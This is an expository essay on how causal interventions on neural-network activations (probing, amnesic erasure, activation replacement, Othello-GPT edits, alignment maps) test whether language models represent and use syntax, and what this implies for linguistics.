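A probe may recover a tree from a network's activations even if the network does nothing with it. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes three conditions on representation from philosophers of cognitive science and turns each into a test. Suppose we want to know whether a network's activations represent the number of a sentence's subject, singular or plural:

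| Condition | Test |
|---|---|
| The activations carry information about number | A probe can predict number from them |
| The network uses this information for its task | Erasing the information makes the output worse |
| An activation can misrepresent number | Shifting the activation from plural to singular changes the output as a singular subject would |

Harding's own version of the third test is narrower: correcting a mistaken activation must improve the output. Suppose BERT rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and we suspect that one of its activations marks "waltzes" as a verb. If we change that activation to mark the word as a noun, BERT should become more likely to accept the sentence.

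*Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the third condition, partly because a system can reliably succeed at a task using a mostly inaccurate representation. The test is still worth keeping, because almost any damage can make a network's output worse, but random damage is unlikely to produce the particular change that the hypothesis predicts.

### Changing the number of a subject

Suppose a model has read "The keys to the cabinet" and is about to predict "are". To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that its activation at "cabinet" is just two numbers, 5 and 0. A linear probe uses the direction a = (0.6, 0.8), along which activations have a positive value when the subject is plural and a negative value when it is singular.

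Erasure works like this:

1. Calculate the activation's value along a, which is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 3.
2. Subtract 3 times a, or (1.8, 2.4), from the activation. This leaves (3.2, −2.4), whose value along a is zero.
3. Run the remaining layers on the new activation. If they relied on this direction for number, the model should lose its preference for "are".

Activation replacement also needs a second sentence, "The key to the cabinet". Let its activation be (−6, 2), which has a value of −2 along a. Call the first activation b and the second s:

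1. Calculate b + (s·a − b·a)a, where s·a and b·a are the two values along a. This gives (5, 0) + (−2 − 3)(0.6, 0.8) = (2, −4).
2. Put the result in place of the first activation and run the remaining layers.
3. See whether the model now prefers "is", although the sentence it read was about keys.

Both methods change the activation only along the direction a. Researchers can also replace the whole activation, but this changes everything that differs between the two sentences.

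Harding insists that an edit should leave other information unchanged. If erasing information about number also disrupted the model's information about which noun is the subject, the model might lose its preference for "are" without having used the information about number. No one can check every other property, so Harding suggests training probes for those that could plausibly matter and checking that the edit hardly changes their predictions.

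### Erasing grammar from BERT

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) erased several grammatical properties from BERT's last layer. They trained a linear probe, removed the directions it used, and repeated the process until no probe could do better than guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Before any directions were removed, BERT's accuracy was 94 per cent because it could see the words it had to predict.

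| Information erased | Probe accuracy before erasure | Word prediction after erasure | Word prediction after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations, such as subject | 76% | 7% | 12% |
| Detailed word classes | 90% | 12% | 56% |
| Broad word classes | 92% | 62% | 90% |
| Where phrases begin | 85% | 94% | 94% |
| Where phrases end | 83% | 94% | 94% |

The last two rows clearly show information that researchers can decode but the rest of the network doesn't need, though only for the last layer. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted and erased phrase boundaries from earlier layers, erasing them from the middle layers worsened predictions most. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries in its middle layers and still retain traces of them in the last.

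The large effect in the first row came from erasing grammatical relations, which meant removing 738 directions from activations of only 768 numbers, and random removal did nearly as much harm. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment and found that random removal hurt more than targeted removal for two of the three properties. They then tried two newer methods that remove only about one direction per label. With these, erasing grammatical relations reduced accuracy from 94 per cent to 79 or 87 per cent, while random removal left it at about 94.

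BERT seems to use this information, but the effect is 7 to 15 percentage points instead of 87. The experiment also doesn't test whether BERT uses a tree, because we can know that a word is an object without knowing which verb it is the object of.

### Editing the parse of an ambiguous sentence

In *What if This Modified That?*, Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021) gave BERT sentences with a missing word, such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog … falling". The missing word should be "were" if "the boy and the dog" is a constituent, and "was" if "the dog" begins a new clause. They trained a structural probe to read syntax trees from BERT's activations, then adjusted those activations in small steps until the probe gave the tree they wanted, without changing the words of the sentence.

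With their best probe, editing towards the "were" tree in layers 6 to 14, and some others, made plural verbs significantly more likely in a set of 243 sentences. They got similar results with another 60 sentences, such as "When the dog scratched the vet … ran". Here the missing word is a noun or pronoun like "she" if the dog scratched the vet, and an adverb like "immediately" if the vet belongs to the next clause. The second set matters because the edits to the first might have worked simply by making the subject look plural.

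Their best probe was a small three-layer neural network, which might be able to work out a tree by itself. Control tasks would make us suspicious of it. But if the probe had produced the tree itself, we would have no particular reason to expect BERT's predictions to change accordingly when researchers edited the activations to suit the probe. An intervention can therefore give us reason to trust a probe that is too powerful to trust on its accuracy alone.

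A version of BERT trained to answer questions gave no consistent result. The researchers asked it questions such as "Who had the telescope?" after "The girl saw the boy with the telescope", and concluded that it might not use the syntax their probes detected.

The following year, Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, found that this conclusion was premature. If an activation contains two copies of the tree, the probe might use one while the later layers use the other. An edit made to change the probe's output would then change only the first copy, so the model's answer would stay the same even though the model uses syntax.

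To look for duplication, they measured how much information each half of an activation carried about each word's depth in the tree. For the question-answering model, the first half carried 2.7 units of information, the second 2.8, and both together 2.8, so nearly all of this information was present in both halves. They then trained new probes while hiding a random part of each activation, which forced the probes to learn every copy. Edits made with these probes did change the model's answers in the predicted direction.

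They also wrote 288 harder questions, such as "What was green?" after "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which was green". Editing the activations towards the correct tree improved the model's answers, as Harding's third condition requires. Two other models, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, showed no sign of using syntax, but the 2021 result is a reason not to treat this as proof that they don't.

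### One mechanism for several constructions

BERT is now mainly of historical interest, and recent experiments address more specific questions about grammar. In Chomsky's explanation of the question about sonatas, a phrase moves to the front and leaves an empty position behind. Linguists call the phrase a filler and the empty position a gap. They find the same pattern in many constructions, including "I know who the man liked", "It was the boy that the man liked" and "The boy, the man liked". A language model might handle all of these with one mechanism or learn each separately.

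Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, investigated this in three models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. After "I know who the man liked", the sentence can end. After "I know that the man liked", it needs something like "him". They used the replacement formula above, but trained the direction instead of taking it from a probe. They kept the model's own weights fixed and adjusted the direction so that the replacement would make the model predict the other sentence's continuation. They trained directions on some of seven constructions and tested them on the others.

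The directions transferred to the new constructions much better than to two controls. One was subject-verb agreement, and the other used pairs like "ran" and "liked", after which the model also predicts either a full stop or "him", but for reasons unrelated to fillers. Without the second control, the directions could have been encoding only that a full stop was coming.

The transfer was stronger when both fillers were people or both were things, although the usual accounts of these constructions make no such distinction. It was weak when the researchers trained a direction on sentences with one clause and tested it on sentences with two. They used only English sentences built from templates.

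Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, looked for the same mechanism in a small model trained on about 100 million words, roughly what a child hears by the age of 12. They compared questions ("What did the student read?") with fronted objects ("The book, the student read"), which are very rare in speech to children. Their score is the logarithm of how much the replacement multiplies the odds of the new continuation:

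| Direction trained on | Tested on questions | Tested on fronted objects |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10.56 | 6.21 |
| Fronted objects | 7.82 | 9.79 |

A score of 6.21 means the odds rose about 500-fold, so a good deal transfers even in the worst case. But transfer was consistently better within a construction than between constructions, and each score comes from the layer with the largest effect. Desai and Nair also warn that punctuation might have influenced the results.

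Evans and Davies would count a shared cause like this as evidence that the model embodies something general about fillers and gaps. The shared cause doesn't show that the model moves phrases, because a single direction may record only that a filler has not yet been matched with its gap. Theories of grammar with and without movement both predict such a record, so we can't tell from the experiments which kind of theory describes the model.

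### The board inside Othello-GPT

The best-known intervention of this kind used a model trained on a board game rather than on language. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of legal Othello moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. A probe with one hidden layer classified each square as black, white or empty from the model's activations, with an error rate below 2 per cent.

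The researchers then changed the colour of a disc in the activations and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Measured against those moves, the change reduced the network's average number of errors per position from about 2.7 to about 0.1. The method worked equally well for boards that no legal game could produce, so the network could not have been recalling positions from its training.

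Linear probes had failed to find the board, which suggested that the network stored it in some complicated form. In 2023 Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that a linear probe works very well if it labels each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. Li's team had therefore been right that the network represented the board, but had described the discs by colour when the network represented them by player. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg could also change the network's predictions by adding a direction to its activations.

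This is strong evidence, because the edits produced moves that only the altered board would allow. It is compatible with the later finding by Vafa, Chang and colleagues that an Othello network doesn't generalise by board position when it learns a new task.

### States the network never enters

An edited activation may be one that no real sentence would produce. Neither sentence in the example about the keys produced the activation (2, −4). Harding notes that an edit can push activations so far from their usual values that the network behaves strangely, and that the strangeness may grow with every layer. This may have happened in the 2022 experiments, where some of the strongest edits to the question-answering model made its answers worse again, and the researchers suspected that they had created abnormal activations.

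A subtler version of this problem can produce a convincing but false result. Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Nanda described it in 2023. Suppose that an activation consists of two numbers:

- The first is 1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one, but later layers ignore it. The network gets number to the verb by another route.
- The second is always 0 for real sentences. If it were negative, later layers would favour "is".

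The direction halfway between the two is a = (0.71, 0.71). Replacing the value for "keys" along it with the value for "key" changes the activation from (1, 0) to (0, −1), and the model switches to "is". The edit switches on a pathway that no sentence ever uses, so it only appears to show that the network uses this activation for number.

A simple check in this example is to replace the whole activation with the one from the "key" sentence, (−1, 0). This changes nothing, and the result is easier to trust because the network really does produce that activation. Researchers can also check whether edited activations resemble those from real sentences.

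The worry is less serious for Othello-GPT. Its impossible boards are certainly outside its training, but a malfunctioning network would be very unlikely to predict the legal moves on them. An unfamiliar state can therefore be good evidence when the hypothesis makes a detailed prediction about it, though a switch between "is" and "are" is a much less detailed prediction.

### Several explanations that pass the same test

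Take a network whose hidden layer copies three numbers, x, y and z, and whose output layer adds them all at once. One hypothesis is that the network first adds x and y and then adds z. Another is that it first adds y and z and then adds x. We can test both by replacing the intermediate sum for the inputs 1, 2 and 3 with the sum for 10, 20 and 30:

| Hypothesis | Intermediate sum | Replaced with | Predicted output | Hidden layer after the edit | Actual output |
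|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add x and y first | 3 | 30 | 30 + 3 = 33 | 28, 2, 3 | 33 |
| Add y and z first | 5 | 50 | 1 + 50 = 51 | 1, 47, 3 | 51 |

Both hypotheses pass, and would pass for any other numbers, although the network never calculates either intermediate sum. The edits are linear and produce normal states. This is Quine's problem of whether to divide ABC into AB and C or into A and BC, and it remains even though we can alter everything inside the system.

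Researchers can start with an algorithm and look for it in a network, or find the parts of the network that matter and then work out what they do. In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues tried both approaches on networks small enough to search thoroughly. They found that neither leads to a unique explanation, and that this problem is widespread. Different parts of one network could reproduce its behaviour, the same part could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could pass the intervention tests.

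To test whether a network implements an algorithm, researchers need a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. In the experiments on fillers and gaps this map was a single direction, but it could be any function. The same year, Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, an unrestricted map can align almost any algorithm with almost any network. They even achieved a perfect alignment score with language models that had random weights and couldn't do the task.

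The trick is much like Anderson's map f, which let a system with propositions imitate one with pictures. As long as the activations still distinguish the inputs, a sufficiently powerful map can recover the input from them, run the algorithm itself and convert the result into an activation that produces the right output. The map then contains the algorithm, just as an overly powerful probe may contain the tree.

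The natural reply is to restrict which maps are allowed. Boguraev and colleagues allow only a single direction, and Harding would allow only probes that plausibly extract information the way the later layers do. This is sensible, but the conclusion then depends on an assumption about how networks store information. Othello-GPT's representation of the board, for example, did not seem to be linear until someone tried different labels. Allowing only linear maps also would not help with the network that adds three numbers.

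Another reply, from Atticus Geiger, Harding and Thomas Icard in 2025, is that questions about which computation a system implements are best explored in connection with generalisation and prediction. There is no obvious reason why a map that performs the whole computation itself would succeed with kinds of input it was not trained on. The best feature of the filler-gap experiments is that the researchers tested each direction on constructions it had not been trained on. Testing generalisation won't always single out one explanation, however, because both ways of adding three numbers generalise perfectly.

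Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, count two explanations as the same if any network that implements one must also implement the other. Whether a network implements an explanation depends on which maps between explanation and network are permitted. If every map is allowed, an uninformative explanation fits every network with the right outputs. A complete description of one network, with only one map allowed, fits that network alone.

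In practice, they compare networks without first explaining them. They make variants of each network by changing parts that don't matter to the task, then see whether they can tell the two groups apart by their activations. As a test, they wrote six programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, four by sorting the list and two by counting. They built 100 networks from each program. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, networks built from different sorting programs averaged 0.43, compared with 0.01 for a sorting network and a counting network.

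The method evidently detects real differences between algorithms, but not differences between activations that a linear map can undo. It would therefore not distinguish the three small networks that calculate a sum and a difference, although one does the arithmetic in its first layer and another in its second. Whether the same explanation applies to all three networks depends on what we want to explain.

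### Whether interventions are behavioural evidence

*Schrödinger's Tree* (2021) equates a language model's behaviour with the probabilities it gives to outputs, and its representations with its hidden states. An intervention involves both, since researchers change a hidden state and then usually look at the outputs. A sceptic could say that the result is just more behavioural evidence about a slightly different network.

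The sceptic is right that researchers observe outputs, but wrong to conclude that interventions can tell us no more than ordinary behaviour. The networks that calculate a sum and a difference respond identically to every possible input. If we give each of them 5 and 3 and then add 1 to the first hidden number, they respond differently:

| Network | Hidden numbers before the edit | Outputs before | Outputs after |
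|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 and 3 | 8 and 2 | 9 and 3 |
| Second | 8 and 2 | 8 and 2 | 9 and 2 |
| Third | 13 and 8 | 8 and 2 | 8 and 4 |

The same goes for Buller's arithmetical machine. If it doubles 6 to get 12, changing the stored 12 to 13 will change its output from 126 to 127. If it follows the other procedure, it has no 12 to change. An intervention therefore provides internal evidence even when its effect appears in the output.

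Evans's evidence from lost words falls in between. Brain damage alters a speaker's internal states, and the experimenter sees the result in what the speaker can still understand. But the experimenter doesn't choose what to damage, usually can't undo it and may not know exactly what has changed. With a network, researchers can edit one direction in one layer, keep the sentence the same and rerun the unedited network for comparison.

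Researchers can also measure an intervention's effects inside the network. Elazar and colleagues erased information about word classes from one layer of BERT and then probed the later ones. When they erased it from one of the first seven layers, with all the words visible, later layers recovered most of it, and probe accuracy fell by only 6 to 13 percentage points. When they erased it from higher layers, accuracy fell by 17 to 46 points. Someone who looked only at BERT's final predictions might see no effect from an early erasure and conclude that the network had never used the information, when later layers had rebuilt it.

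## How far the machine-learning debate repeats the linguistic one

By the end of the 1970s, linguists and psychologists had already had several of the arguments that researchers now have about language models. Four of them have a fairly close counterpart:

| About people | About networks | Shared problem |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers' judgements reveal their grammar | Minimal-pair scores reveal a model's grammar | Different internal structures would give the same answers |
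| The number of transformations fails to predict how hard a sentence is | Probe scores fail to predict how well models handle grammar | We can't tell which assumption is false |
| Anderson's map lets a system with propositions mimic one with pictures | An unrestricted map aligns almost any algorithm with almost any network | The map may do work that we credit to the system |
| The best theory of the judgements is true of the mind | The best explanation of the interventions is true of the network | It is unclear how much of the explanation has to match something inside |

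Linguists infer a speaker's competence mainly from acceptability judgements, and Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, hold that this method works "just as well" for language models. But if speakers firmly reject a sentence that a grammar allows, linguists have to change the grammar or find another cause, such as memory. Researchers testing a model instead take the grammar as the standard and mark the model wrong when it prefers a sentence that the grammar forbids.

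In *Large language models have learned to use language*, Lupyan (2025) calls it unscientific to judge models by how well they fit one theory of language. Researchers can avoid this by comparing models with speakers. In a commentary printed with Futrell and Mahowald's article, Bjarki Ármannsson and colleagues describe such a test on a pattern of gender agreement in Icelandic. Native speakers accepted 99 per cent of the grammatical sentences and 0.3 per cent of the ungrammatical ones. The best of the 2024 models was right 57 per cent of the time, and almost all of them did worse than chance.

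The second parallel is closer. When the derivational theory of complexity failed, psychologists could blame any of three assumptions. Researchers whose probe scores fail to predict grammatical accuracy can blame three similar ones: that the linguists' trees are right, that networks use them, and that a probe's score measures how available a tree is to the network. These researchers have an advantage over the psychologists because they can edit the tree in a network's activations and observe the effect.

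In *Schrödinger's Tree*, Artur Kulmizev and Joakim Nivre describe a mismatch in the other direction. Koustuv Sinha and colleagues trained models on text with scrambled word order, and a probe could still decode syntax trees from them with considerable accuracy. After further training on ordinary text, these models did nearly as well as normal ones on tests of language understanding. Kulmizev and Nivre warn against concluding that such models ignore syntax, since word order is only one way a language marks it. In "chases the cats the dog", for example, the singular verb ending lets an English speaker work out that the dog is doing the chasing.

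In the third parallel, the newer result is more discouraging. Anderson thought evidence from inside the brain might settle what behaviour could not, but the theorem about alignment maps applies even when researchers can see and change every state. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), their reply to 25 commentaries, Futrell and Mahowald accept the warning that an overly expressive method can find structure that isn't there.

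Pylyshyn's reply to Chomsky applies almost unchanged to the fourth parallel. Chomsky held that if the best theory posits a rule, we should accept that the speaker has it. Pylyshyn answered that everyone agrees with this, and that the question is what "having" a rule commits us to. The same question arises for the experiments on fillers and gaps, because a mechanism that several constructions share need not move phrases.

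Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Futrell and Mahowald call a pattern real if it makes a system much simpler to predict, even if it matches no single mechanism. People believe that the moon is not made of cheese without ever having thought about it, so there is probably nothing in the head that consistently corresponds to the belief. Grammatical structure may be real in the same way in both people and networks. This is a good reason not to reject grammar just because a network's weights look messy. It doesn't answer Quine, though, because two grammars that generate the same sentences might simplify prediction equally well, and then both would be real. Futrell and Mahowald treat the search for mechanisms as a further, important task.

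### What researchers can do with a network

Researchers can record, alter and rerun a network at will. They can also train a new one only on text they choose, whereas nobody could control a child's exposure to language this way. Kabir Ahuja and colleagues trained networks on English-like text in which subjects and verbs were always adjacent, so it contained nothing like "The key to the cabinets is on the table". That text fits equally well with a rule that verbs agree with their subject and a rule that they agree with the nearest noun. The networks still preferred "is" to "are" in the sentence about the key, as the first rule predicts.

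Retraining also helps with questions that a single finished model can't answer. Kulmizev and Nivre distinguish whether a model does learn some aspect of syntax, whether it can, and whether it needs to for a given task. One success shows that it can, but no number of failures rules it out. For example, Linzen and colleagues got poor results on the harder agreement sentences, but Gulordava and colleagues got good ones two years later with the same kind of network. Whether a model needs syntax is the hardest question to answer. If extra training in syntax doesn't improve its performance on a task, the task may not require syntax. Before concluding this, researchers have to show that the model learned the syntax and used it for the task.

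Networks are no easier to study than people in one respect, because no programmer wrote their grammar, so we can't ask one what it is. Futrell and Mahowald deny that studying models means swapping one black box for another, because researchers know exactly how a model is built and what text it learned from. This is true of openly published models such as Pythia and OLMo, but much less true of commercial ones. Even for open models, this knowledge reveals far less about the network's procedure than reading a program would.

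### Competence and performance in a network

Someone who gets lost in "The boat the sailor the dog bit built sank" can usually work it out with more time or a pencil. This helps to justify the claim that they knew the grammar all along and just ran out of memory. It is harder to say what would count as a similar failure in a network, which never gets tired or distracted. Millière suggests two possibilities:

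- An activation misrepresents something, and correcting it improves the output. In 2018, Mario Giulianelli and colleagues took sentences on which a network got agreement wrong, and adjusted its activations so that a probe's answer moved closer to the correct number. The network then did better.
- Several mechanisms compete to control the output. For example, one might find the subject while another copies the number of the nearest noun, and sometimes the wrong one wins.

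Giulianelli's experiment shows that the rest of the network can use the correct grammatical number when it has it. But the researchers supplied that number, so the network may never have worked it out for itself. Competing mechanisms are a better analogy for the linguists' distinction between competence and performance, because the network already contains the right answer. Researchers could switch off the nearest-noun mechanism and see whether the errors disappear. They would still have to explain why finding the subject counts as competence and copying the nearest noun as interference, since the network learned both by predicting words. Linguists can point out that limited memory affects mental arithmetic as well as syntax, which suggests that the limit isn't part of the grammar. Researchers could make a similar argument if they found that the interfering mechanism also did other jobs in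 the network.

Millière also warns against comparing a model's actual behaviour with an idealised human's. Futrell and Mahowald report that people choose the right verb about 85 per cent of the time in sentences like the one about the keys. GPT-2 favoured the right verb every time when the subject was plural and 79 per cent of the time when it was singular. We need a further reason to excuse people's errors as failures of performance but treat the model's as ignorance. But if we excuse every error, no behaviour could count against a model. Researchers who blame interference therefore need independent evidence of it, just as linguists do when they blame memory.

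The philosopher Gabe Dupre uses the distinction to argue that language models can tell linguists little about human competence. As Millière presents it, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. There is a large gap between human competence and performance.
2. Language models learn to imitate performance, since they learn to predict text that people have written.
3. So a model can be very good at this without acquiring anything like human competence.
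4. So even if interventions reveal how the model does it, we can't infer that people do it in the same way.

Dupre grants that a model might acquire human-like rules, though he would find it surprising. He also allows that networks could give indirect evidence about which kinds of competence a child could develop or a brain could contain. Millière replies that the first premise is controversial, since many linguists think the gap is small. The case for a large gap also rested partly on the claim that nobody could learn a grammar just from hearing people talk, and the success of language models makes that claim harder to believe.

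However, the conclusion doesn't really depend on the first premise. Even if people's performance reflected their competence perfectly, a network could match that performance with a different mechanism, as Anderson's theorem and the three small arithmetic networks show. Models that are better at predicting text also aren't always better at predicting human performance. Cory Shain and colleagues found in 2022 that a small version of GPT-2 predicted people's reading times better than the much larger GPT-3 did.

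### Whether networks tell us anything about people

Chomsky told Millière that language models can in principle tell us "nothing about language, language acquisition, human cognition, anything". If he is right, no experiment on a network could matter. Johan Bolhuis and colleagues, in another of the commentaries on Futrell and Mahowald, also call the models useless for linguistics. They argue that models calculate probabilities for strings of words, whereas the human mind builds hierarchical structures. Futrell and Mahowald reply that a system can learn from strings and still represent more than strings, just as children learn from sounds and represent more than sounds. They are right that whether language models do this is a question for experiments.

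Bolhuis and colleagues have a better argument about impossible languages, which break rules that all human languages seem to follow. If models learn impossible languages as easily as real ones, they can hardly explain why human languages are the way they are. Kallini and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, trained GPT-2 on English and on altered versions of it. One version shuffled the words according to a fixed formula, and another put a marker of agreement exactly four tokens away from the verb. GPT-2 learned real English faster than any altered version. Bolhuis and colleagues object that the differences were small except when the words were in random order and so didn't form a language. They also cite two studies in which models learned backwards English just as well as normal English.

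Both sides appeal to an experiment in which Mariacristina Musso and colleagues (2003) taught people real and impossible rules of Italian. Futrell and Mahowald point out that people learned the impossible rules about as quickly and accurately as the real ones, while Bolhuis and colleagues point out that brain activity in a network including Broca's area differed between the two. Both observations can be correct, so a model that learns two languages equally well may still process them differently, and we would have to look inside it to find out.

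Other critics would accept evidence from networks only if the networks learned the key properties of language from roughly as much language as a child hears. Steven Piantadosi argues that language models undermine nearly every strong claim that language is innate, because they can handle agreement, pronouns and whole conversations. Roni Katzir and colleagues reply that the models have not learned some key properties of language, and that they train on far more words than any child hears. In the first BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on more childlike amounts of data, the best model trained on 100 million words scored only about 3 per cent below people on BLiMP. But in another study, small models did not learn to form yes/no questions as children do. Lidz and Howitt, in *LLMs are not children*, argue that formal linguistics still explains both human languages and the course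 of children's learning better than the models do.

Millière thinks a model's successes are stronger evidence here than its failures. If a model learns a construction from a realistic amount of text, without seeing anything or talking to anyone, a child could presumably learn it without an innate rule for it. That doesn't show that children do learn it this way.

Marco Baroni has proposed treating a trained network as a linguistic theory in its own right, because it predicts which sentences speakers will accept, and speakers' judgements would be the evidence for it. On this view, though, a network could be an excellent theory of what people accept without explaining anything about how they judge sentences. Such a theory would reach only the lowest of Pylyshyn's grades. Futrell (2026) wants something in between, and describes models as systems to compare with people, not as replacements for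 theories of the human mind.

The main reason to expect the comparison to be useful is what Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins call the contravariance principle. A hard problem with many competing constraints has fewer solutions than an easy one such as sorting a list, so systems that solve it are likely to resemble one another. For example, networks trained to recognise objects develop edge detectors much like those in the visual cortex. Futrell and Mahowald think that language is hard in the same way. The linguist Philip Resnik doubts this, because language divides into quite separate subproblems. He gives the example of sharks, which find prey by sensing electric fields, and dolphins, which use echoes. Futrell and Mahowald answer that dolphin scientists would learn a great deal from a shark whose brain they could examine. They surely would, but mostly about ways of catching prey in general, and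 they would still have to study dolphins to find out which one dolphins use.

Futrell and Mahowald's thought experiment suggests the same limit. Linguists use c-command, a relation between positions in a syntax tree, to explain facts such as why "he" can't refer to Fred in "He thinks Fred is clever". Suppose that one neuron in a model were positive exactly when one word c-commanded another. Futrell and Mahowald would conclude that c-command is useful for processing English, that a system can learn it without much built-in knowledge of language, and that a brain might represent it in the same way. They wouldn't conclude that brains do represent it. If researchers found no such neuron, they would learn even less, because they might have used the wrong method, or models might manage without c-command even though people need it.

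A discovery about a network can still suggest what to look for in people. Yair Lakretz and colleagues studied how networks track agreement in nested clauses, and their findings led to new, correct predictions about people's performance. This is evidence that the mechanisms in networks and people have something in common, though a different mechanism with the same weaknesses would have led to the same predictions.
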